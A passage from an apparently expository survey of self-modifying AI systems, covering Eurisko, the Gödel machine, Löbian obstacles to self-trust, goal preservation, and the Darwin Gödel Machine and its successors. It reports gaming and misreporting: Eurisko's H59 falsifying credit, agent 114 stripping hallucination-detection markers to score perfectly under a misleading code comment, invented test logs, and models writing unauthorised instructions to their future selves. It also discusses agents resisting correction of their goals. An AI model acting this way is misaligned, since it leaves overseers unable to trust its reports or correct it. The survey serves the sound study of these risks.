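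Removing conditions joined by AND caused similar trouble. When the order of the conditions doesn't matter, removing one makes the test less strict. But programmers also use AND to mean "do this, then that", as in "check that the file exists AND read it". Removing the first part leaves a program that tries to read missing files. An editor has to know what the code is for to tell the two uses apart. Eurisko eventually produced a heuristic that made this distinction, but its attempts to modify its own control code, which chose what to work on and which heuristics to run, always caused bugs.

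Dividing code into small, typed pieces therefore makes it easier to predict whether an edited program will still run, and roughly what the edited part will do. It helps much less in predicting whether the edit will improve the program. For example, H12′ differed from H12 by a single connective in one slot but was useless, and H59 ran without trouble but did something nobody wanted.

Haase thought that a program must start with a close match between code and meaning and also preserve it as the program changes. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) gives the example of the operation that led AM to numbers, which replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. Lenat named the resulting lists "numbers". The change was sensible, but AM used the operation only once, because it worked by recognising simple changes to a list's structure, such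 as reordering its items, and a list of identical symbols had no such structure left to find.

Lenat addressed this problem by letting heuristics revise one another as the subject changed. Haase instead designed Cyrano to express every new concept in the same basic form as the old ones, so the program could apply the same methods to it. This limits how the program can represent what it discovers, but it gives people a better idea of what the next change will start from.

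## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

Eurisko kept heuristics that had earned credit, and H59 earned its credit by falsifying the records. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test for accepting changes in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal better than leaving the software alone. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

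Schmidhuber proved theorems about the Gödel machine but reported no working version, so there is no behaviour to compare with the predictions. The theorems still show how strong a guarantee about a self-modifying system could be, and what it would require.

### How the machine works

The machine's initial program has two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher.

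A utility function expresses the goal as a number to maximise. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. For a pump controller, designers might give a reward for every hour the tank stays within its limits and subtract the cost of electricity. The total also takes into account time spent searching for proofs, because the machine could have used that time to earn rewards.

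The searcher builds proofs from axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them. The axioms describe the initial program, the utility function, how each instruction changes the machine's memory, which events bring rewards or costs, and whatever people know about the environment. That knowledge may be only a set of possible probability distributions. The axioms also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as some programs can print their own code.

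The searcher tries many short programs called proof techniques, each of which attempts to build a proof. It works in phases and gives more time to techniques that the designers considered more likely to succeed. In phase *i*, a technique to which they assigned probability *P* runs for up to 2<sup>*i*</sup> × *P* steps. In the tenth phase, a technique with probability 1/4 gets up to 256 steps and one with probability 1/1,024 gets one. These limits double with each phase.

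Proof techniques can add lines to a proof only through a few built-in instructions, none of which can insert an invalid step. One copies in an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. A third turns something the machine has read from its own memory into a theorem, such as "these four bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555".

A technique can also write a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. An instruction called *check* then looks at the last line of the proof to see whether it is a "target theorem", which has this form:

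utility of switching to the candidate at time *t* > utility of not switching at time *t*

If it is, and time *t* has not yet passed, *check* sets a switch bit to 1 and hands control to the candidate. Nothing else in the initial program can set that bit or start the candidate. The candidate may then rewrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the current input.

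### The optimality theorem

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find something better. The target theorem therefore compares the candidate with both the current program and everything the search might still produce.

Suppose a pump controller built this way has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 units of reward an hour. If it keeps searching, in 100 hours it will find a program that earns 12 an hour. It is now evaluating two candidate programs that each earn 11 an hour. Candidate A deletes the proof searcher, and candidate B keeps it.

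| Choice | First 100 hours | Remaining 900 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't switch | 10 an hour | 12 an hour | 11,800 |
| Switch to A | 11 an hour | 11 an hour | 11,000 |
| Switch to B | 11 an hour | 12 an hour | 11,900 |

The current program would earn 10,000 if it never changed. Candidate A is better, but the machine can't adopt it because waiting is better than switching to A. The machine can adopt candidate B if it finds a proof.

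Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the designers can write the utility function formally and that the axioms don't contradict one another. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem already compares switching with waiting, and waiting includes every later candidate. A rewrite's utility includes its effects on later rewrites, so Schmidhuber sees no need for a separate guarantee about those. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, notes that the theorem also covers rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

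Schmidhuber calls such rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal only relative to the axioms and to what this particular searcher would later find, so the new program may not be the best one possible.

The axioms also have to be true, since consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that the valve sensor never fails, the machine might correctly deduce that it should delete the code for handling sensor faults. Even with true axioms, a rewrite is an improvement only in expectation, so a particular one may turn out badly. Real hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability.

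The guarantee also differs from the pump controller's valve test, which forbids one action however useful it might seem, because a target theorem does not forbid any particular action. If the designers had set too small a penalty for running the pump against a closed valve, the machine could prove that doing so was worthwhile.

### Which change, and when

Someone who accepts the assumptions knows, before turning the machine on, that every change will be an improvement by the machine's own measure. The content and timing of the changes are much harder to predict, because they depend on the order of the search, which proofs exist, and inputs that haven't arrived yet. An observer could run an exact copy with the same inputs, but would learn about a rewrite only when the copy found it.

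Schmidhuber's examples of possible rewrites vary widely. The machine might change only how it divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs. If it had a 100-year life and a hard problem, it might spend ten years building faster hardware. If it could earn the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would make it very easy to predict.

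The Gödel machine might also never change itself. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. Rice's theorem, which rules out a universal program checker, gives further examples. Schmidhuber argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems too strong, because people often adopt unproved improvements that do well in tests, as Digital's engineers did with XCON. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses testing instead of proof.

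Language models have made it much easier to prove that ordinary software meets a written specification. A Gödel machine's target theorem is instead about how well the machine will perform for the rest of its lifetime, so proving it requires axioms about the machine's environment as well as its code.

Lenat had to protect some of Eurisko's code from its heuristics. The Gödel machine has no permanently protected software, and even *check* can be rewritten. Its guarantee lasts only because each new version has to pass the old version's test. If the new version will make decisions by finding proofs, the old version needs a reason to rely on those proofs, which is surprisingly hard to supply.

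### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem with colleagues at workshops run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they treated self-modification as building a successor. A "tiling" agent is one whose decision system approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obvious way to design one fails because of a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

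Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough to do arithmetic and to express statements about what T can prove. Löb's theorem states that, for any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

According to the theorem, T can prove the statement in quotation marks only if it can also prove P itself, even though the statement means only that T would not prove P by mistake.

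The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the larger system T\*. Then T\* proves that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. T\* can reproduce this argument, so T\* proves its own consistency.
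4. By Gödel's result, T\* must be inconsistent.
5. T therefore contradicts "P is false", which means that T proves P.

### Why an agent can't approve a successor like itself

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so it needs an argument that covers any action *b*:

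1. The successor does *b* only if T proves "*b* is safe". The parent can prove this in T by examining the successor's code.
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove in T that if the successor does *b*, then *b* is safe.
3. Line 1 takes the parent from "the successor does *b*" to "T proves that *b* is safe". To get from there to "*b* is safe", it needs the statement "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
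4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if T also proves "*b* is safe".
5. The parent would therefore have to be able to prove the safety of every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of a general argument.

A designer can't solve this by giving the agent an axiom that whatever its own system proves is true, including anything it proves with this axiom. The system would then prove "if this system proves that running the pump against a closed valve is safe, then it is safe", and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that running the pump against a closed valve is safe. It would prove every other false statement in the same way.

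A safer option is to give each parent a stronger system than its successor. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the starting system, let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the axiom that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus the same kind of axiom about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A parent that uses T<sub>3</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>2</sub>, because T<sub>3</sub> contains the statement that line 3 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>0</sub>, where the chain ends because no weaker system is left. Starting from T<sub>100</sub> allows 100 successors instead of three, but each can still prove less than its parent, and a self-improving system needs successors that can prove more.

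This seems to be a problem for the Gödel machine too. Candidate B was better than waiting partly because its searcher would later find a program that earned 12 an hour. To prove this without knowing the later program, the machine would have to assume that whatever its own axioms later proved was true. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the searcher, but a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good. Löb's theorem doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites the machine can justify. But there may be far fewer of those than one would expect from the design.

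### Vingean reflection

An agent that improves itself has to judge successors that reason better than it does. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called doing this reliably "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason more abstractly. They called this the Vingean principle, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their work.

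People already do this with machines. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, an entry on an online forum, points out that they could still conclude that it would play to win from how it searched through possible moves. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that a proof can similarly mention the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "Every action that the successor takes is safe." The engineer's guarantee that the pump would never run against a closed valve was also a general statement.

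Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility, does not respect the principle. In the simplest version of the model, the agent works backwards from the end. To evaluate a first move in chess, it must find the best second move after every possible reply, and so on to the end of the game, so it has already planned all its later moves by the time it can choose the first.

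They therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered formal proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Ways around the obstacle

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, describes two main ways around the Löbian obstacle. The first, called Marcello's waterfall, uses a more elaborate sequence of systems that never runs out, so each agent can approve a successor forever. But the agent may then put off its goal forever. If its goal is to drain a tank at some point, it can leave the job to its successor, which it trusts to get the tank drained. If every successor does the same, the tank stays full. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

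A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox, but agents using either version still can't trust an exact copy of themselves. They can trust a slightly different successor, so they have a reason to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. If no acceptable successor is available, an agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will be safe in future.

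The other approach, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals. The agent can rely on the copy's future decisions but not on the copy's answer to a decision the agent faces now, so it has to solve a difficult problem itself even if the copy has just solved it. One commenter thought this was right, because otherwise an agent that was told it was about to take an action would infer that the action must be safe and take it. The summary's author responded by requiring the copy to have reached its decision independently.

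Most of these agents can't trust their own notes either. Suppose an agent that is short of memory proves a difficult statement P and writes it in a notebook. A week later, it can infer from the note that it proved P, but it can't conclude that P is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I proved P" as it would act on P. This solves the notebook problem but not the original problem of approving a successor.

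Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched the first results toward showing this for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

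In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and his co-authors assume that results depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, not on how it reasons. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle, because it has already settled all its future actions.

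Another version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's choices poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now and end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that could lose out this way would have a reason to modify itself.

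To prove that this version has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that there are no such traps. They also assume that each self-modification changes the response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

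### When an agent keeps its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested this argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

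At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses either the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function of its next version. It tries to maximise the sum of its future utilities, each between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utilities count for less.

They give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function, which depends on playing legal moves and winning, with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a steady utility of *r* per move has a total value of *r*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*r*. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.6 per move by playing well, and that a version that didn't care about winning would average 0.1 by the original standard. Everitt and his co-authors compare three kinds of agent,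 which would calculate these values from the next move onwards:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present plan | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present policy, whatever it changes | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The policy that the change would produce | 6 | 1 |

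The hedonistic agent replaces its goal with a constant utility of 1, because that gives the highest possible total. In effect, it evaluates the new goal by the new goal's own standard. In the worst case, it would then act only to survive and keep receiving its reward, and could be hard to stop.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it doesn't consider how the change will affect its play, so it might ruin itself by accident. Designers could easily build an agent like this by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world.

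Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every later version will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still modify itself, for example to compute the same moves faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, which matters more for safety because the designers don't control which one the agent adopts.

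The theorem assumes that the agent starts out perfectly optimal and knows exactly what each modification would do to it. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to changes in its code, so it wouldn't cover a company that shuts down any agent it catches editing itself. The result applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, and a new version might behave badly in others. An agent that can work out the value of every possible future policy doesn't need Vingean reflection, so the theorem leaves open whether an agent with limited computing power could preserve its goals when it builds a smarter successor.

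The theorem also doesn't prevent all forms of cheating. The realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but it might cheat as H59 did, for example by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

A stable goal makes it easier to predict what an agent will aim for, but is a disadvantage if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers intended the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any code that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. An agent that doesn't explore can get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world.

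## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes itself after a test

A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but for most practical programs nobody knows how to find such a proof. For example, giving a programming assistant a new search tool might improve or worsen its performance, depending on the language model it uses. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test. The system edits its own code, tries the new version on a set of programming tasks, and mostly builds on the versions that score well.

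### How a new agent joins the archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The archive starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. In the main experiment, the system repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that have high scores and few working children.
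2. OpenAI's model o1 examines the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems with automatic scoring. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
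5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive with its score. The system discards the others.

For the draw in step 1, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children gets this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

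A poor score therefore makes an agent less likely to produce child agents but does not remove it from the archive. The only strict acceptance test is whether the agent can still edit code, and about half of the new agents passed it.

The agents can change all of their own Python code, including their tools, prompts and workflow. They use this same code to modify themselves, so an edit can improve or damage their ability to make later edits. The protected core contains the language models' weights, the benchmark, and the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

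### Benchmark results and controls

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and hidden tests check the result. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

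The team also ran versions of the system with a part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Every edit builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: every edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

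When the starting agent made every edit, the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from a language model proposing and testing many edits, and the rest came from letting improved agents do the editing. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit impaired every later version.

The comparison was not quite even, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences there are larger than ordinary variation between runs. Someone could therefore probably forecast a fourth run's final score to within several points without knowing which edits would produce it.

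The edits were mostly sensible. One replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that changes only a given piece of text, and makes no change if that text appears more than once. Others had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best. But different implementations of the same idea, such as finer-grained editing, led to very different scores, so reading o1's request would not have been enough to predict its effect well.

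Gains on a benchmark are useful only if they carry over to other work. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although no Polyglot task had influenced its design. The best Polyglot agent showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model inside each agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only 1.3 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

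One weakness in the design is that o1 could see the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposed an improvement, so it could in principle have passed on the answers. The team found no sign of this in the logs and edits. The transfer results are also evidence against it, because answers to particular SWE-bench tasks would not have helped on Polyglot.

A score of 50% on SWE-bench is no longer high. One experiment in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that used GPT-5 mini, a small and newer model, and solved 53.2% of the benchmark's 500 verified tasks before any self-modification. After 8,000 task attempts, the search had raised this to 61.4%. The strongest models of late 2026 do much better. Newer models may also have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, so Wang, Piękos and colleagues also tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, which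 has more recent tasks. With another small model, it solved 27.0% of the "Lite" version, above the previous best of 24.7%.

### Invented test logs and missing markers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or present false information as true. When the record of a task grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without calling the tool. In one case it produced a detailed log showing that six database tests had run and passed in a thousandth of a second, though none of them had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such a log becomes part of the text the model works from, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

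Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitated the record would tend to copy the markers too, so a checking program could detect invented tool calls by looking for markers in the model's own text.

Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for having no detected hallucinations and up to one more for using tools every time it called the model, so the highest possible average was 2. The team hid the checking program from the agents while they modified themselves, because the agents cheated more often when they could see it. The team also told the agents not to change the markers.

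Agent 96, one of two agents that stood out in 150 rounds, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, and later edits included attempted remedies such as deleting an invented tool call from the model's text. This may stop the agent from relying on false results, even if the model keeps producing them.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two edits to the starting agent. The second edit removed the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format. The model could still invent tool calls, but its text no longer contained anything the checking program could detect. A comment in the new code describes the change only as using a structured format instead of text markers, so a reader could mistake it for routine cleanup.

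As with Eurisko's H59, the scoring formula was unchanged, but the records it used had been altered. The agents could not alter the checking program, but they could alter the code that wrote the markers, and one of them defeated the program even though it was hidden. Code outside the agents' control could have recorded every tool call instead, since the commands had to run on a computer that the researchers managed. The checker could then have compared that record with what the model wrote.

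The safeguards in these experiments mostly limited damage and made changes visible. Agents ran in sandboxes, isolated from the rest of the computer, with time limits and restricted internet access. They could modify only their own code. The archive recorded each agent's ancestry and every edit, and people monitored the changes. The team reported no harmful behaviour in the main experiments, and it caught agent 114 by tracing the edits that led to it.

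This worked only after the scoring had ranked agent 114 first, and it depended on people being able to read the edits. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex to understand. They suggest including a part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system but that the system cannot modify. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to Eurisko, which relied on Lenat to remove its bad heuristics, and describes reliable evaluation as still a challenge for today's agents.

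### A high score doesn't mean good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the prediction that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because modifying a coding agent is a programming task. But the agent that scored best on SWE-bench descended from agents in rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents, so an agent's score can be misleading about how its descendants will perform.

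Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested the prediction directly. They borrowed the biological term "clade", which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far:

estimate = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

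Suppose agents A and B have each attempted 60 tasks and have five children, which have attempted 60 tasks each:

| | Own result | Children's results | Estimate for the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 100 of 300 | 130 of 360 (36%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 150 of 300 | 174 of 360 (48%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent because A has the higher score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B because B's children have done better.

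To compare the two approaches, the researchers measured how strongly each system's estimate for an agent correlated with the best score among that agent's descendants. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate, since otherwise the estimate would have included the score it was meant to predict.

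| Estimate based on | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| The agent's own score, in SICA, another self-improving coding agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| The clade's results, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to agents that had attempted more tasks. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller (0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44). Each system also built its own family tree, so the three rows do not describe the same agents.

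The clade estimate led to somewhat better agents and a much faster search. Starting from 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time, partly because it could stop testing unpromising agents early and run more work in parallel. On Polyglot, it reached 30.5% in about a seventh of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine took to reach 27.1%. SICA stopped making progress on SWE-bench partway through, when it kept sending its language model more text than the model could accept.

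A correlation of 0.29 allows only a poor forecast. If an agent's score is one standard deviation above the average, the best straight-line prediction for its best descendant is only 0.29 standard deviations above the average. The clade estimate is better, but only after the system has built and tested some of the agent's descendants. A new agent has none, so its clade estimate is just its own score.

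Testing an agent therefore gives people a fair idea of what it can do now, but a much weaker idea of what it will be like after ten more edits. To learn more, they have to let the system make some of those edits in a sandbox and measure the results. A proof about the next version alone would have a similar limitation, which is why Schmidhuber's target theorem accounts for later rewrites. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes, among other things, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's score matters.

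### How selection inflates a score

When an agent is chosen for scoring highest among many, its score tends to overstate its ability. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each has a 40% chance of solving any given task. On 60 tasks, they will solve 24 on average, but the luckiest will typically solve about 33, or 55%. On 60 new tasks, that agent will solve 24 on average, like the others.

Luck on this scale can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise on SWE-bench. If all 80 agents had been as weak as the starting agent, the best would typically have solved about a third of 60 tasks. The team tested its best agents on 200 tasks, which left less room for luck. But selection may well have inflated the Polyglot result. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, did equally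 well on both.

The problem gets worse if a system can keep adding to what its future versions can do, because some version will eventually fit the test tasks by coincidence. The theorem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, therefore limits the capacity, or VC dimension, of all the system's possible versions taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough. If each of a thousand versions contains one fixed table of answers, no single version has any flexibility, but a system that can choose among them has a thousand chances to match the test.

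Their two-gate rule deals with both problems. It keeps every version within a family of capacity at most *K* and requires the error rate on held-out examples to fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any version in the family, and τ is the real improvement people want from each change.

The margin includes ε twice because the two measurements could be wrong in opposite directions. The old version's true error might be ε lower than measured, and the new version's true error might be ε higher. Even then, a measured improvement of 2ε + τ means a true improvement of τ.

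The theorem gives the size of ε only up to a constant. If the constant is 1, then ε = √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*), where *n* is the number of held-out examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5% and τ at one percentage point, the rule requires these improvements:

| Capacity *K* | Held-out examples | ε | Required fall in measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 47 points | 94 points |
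| 10 | 1,300 | 10 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 130,000 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 100 | 130,000 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

A system that starts with an error rate of 80% could never satisfy the rule with 60 examples, since its error cannot fall by 94 points, but it could accept useful changes with 130,000 examples. The rule also limits how many changes the system can accept. If the true error starts at 80% and no version in the family can get below 50%, the system can accept at most 30 changes, because each one lowers the true error by at least one point.

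People can reuse the same held-out examples for every decision only if they fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine fixes neither. It has no required margin, its agents can add any Python code, and o1 reads the results on the test tasks before proposing the next edit. Still, the transfer tests suggest that many of its improvements were real. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than such worst-case bounds predict. They also leave open how to measure the capacity of a system that changes several parts of itself at once.

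The rule would also have a drawback, because using it to choose which agents stayed in the archive would have excluded the two low-scoring ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. Developers could avoid this by keeping such agents in the archive for the search and applying the rule only when they choose an agent to release.

Protecting the acceptance test preserves the guarantee, but *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that a fixed test has weaknesses. Agents may learn to exploit it, or solve so many of its tasks that it no longer separates good versions from better ones. In the paper's system, the evaluators change along with the agents. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), one evaluator reviews an agent's work on each Polyglot task before the full test. A new evaluator has to pass a check that uses known correct answers and does not depend on any evaluator.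 The system can therefore change its everyday acceptance test, but the criterion for accepting new evaluators, which people chose, stays fixed.

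## Language-model agents that change their own memory, tools and weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed to edit its own code. Agents doing ordinary work also change themselves, usually as a by-product. For example, a customer service agent may save a note about what pleased the last customer, and a coding agent may write a small program that it reuses a month later. Each change can alter the agent's later behavior, and often nobody tests the change before it takes effect.

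### From notes to weights

These changes differ in how long they last and how easily a person can read them:

| What the agent changes | How long the change lasts | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Its summary of a long task | Until the task ends | Plain text |
| Saved memories | Until someone deletes them, though each matters only when the agent retrieves it | Plain text, but its effect depends on which later tasks call it up |
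| Tools and skills | As long as they stay in the agent's library | Code or written procedures, which a programmer can read and test |
| Instruction files | Until someone edits them, and they apply to every task | Plain text |
| Weights | Until someone replaces the model, and they affect everything that runs on it | Billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading |

An agent that saves memories leaves its model fixed and changes what the model reads. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a common arrangement. After each task, the system condenses the record of what happened into a short entry. When a new task *x* arrives, it retrieves the most relevant entries, *M*(*x*), and gives the model both:

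output = model(*x*, *M*(*x*))

The same task can therefore produce a different output next month even if the weights haven't changed. As with the pump controller's overrides, nobody can know today what the memory will contain next month, because that depends on tasks that haven't arrived yet.

A memory can also gain influence after the agent saves it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store something from the authority to affect a later decision. For example, a note that one customer was happy with a refund starts as a record, but it works much like a rule if the agent reads it before every later complaint and acts on it. Temporary summaries can also carry instructions. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised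 instructions into summaries they would read later in the same task.

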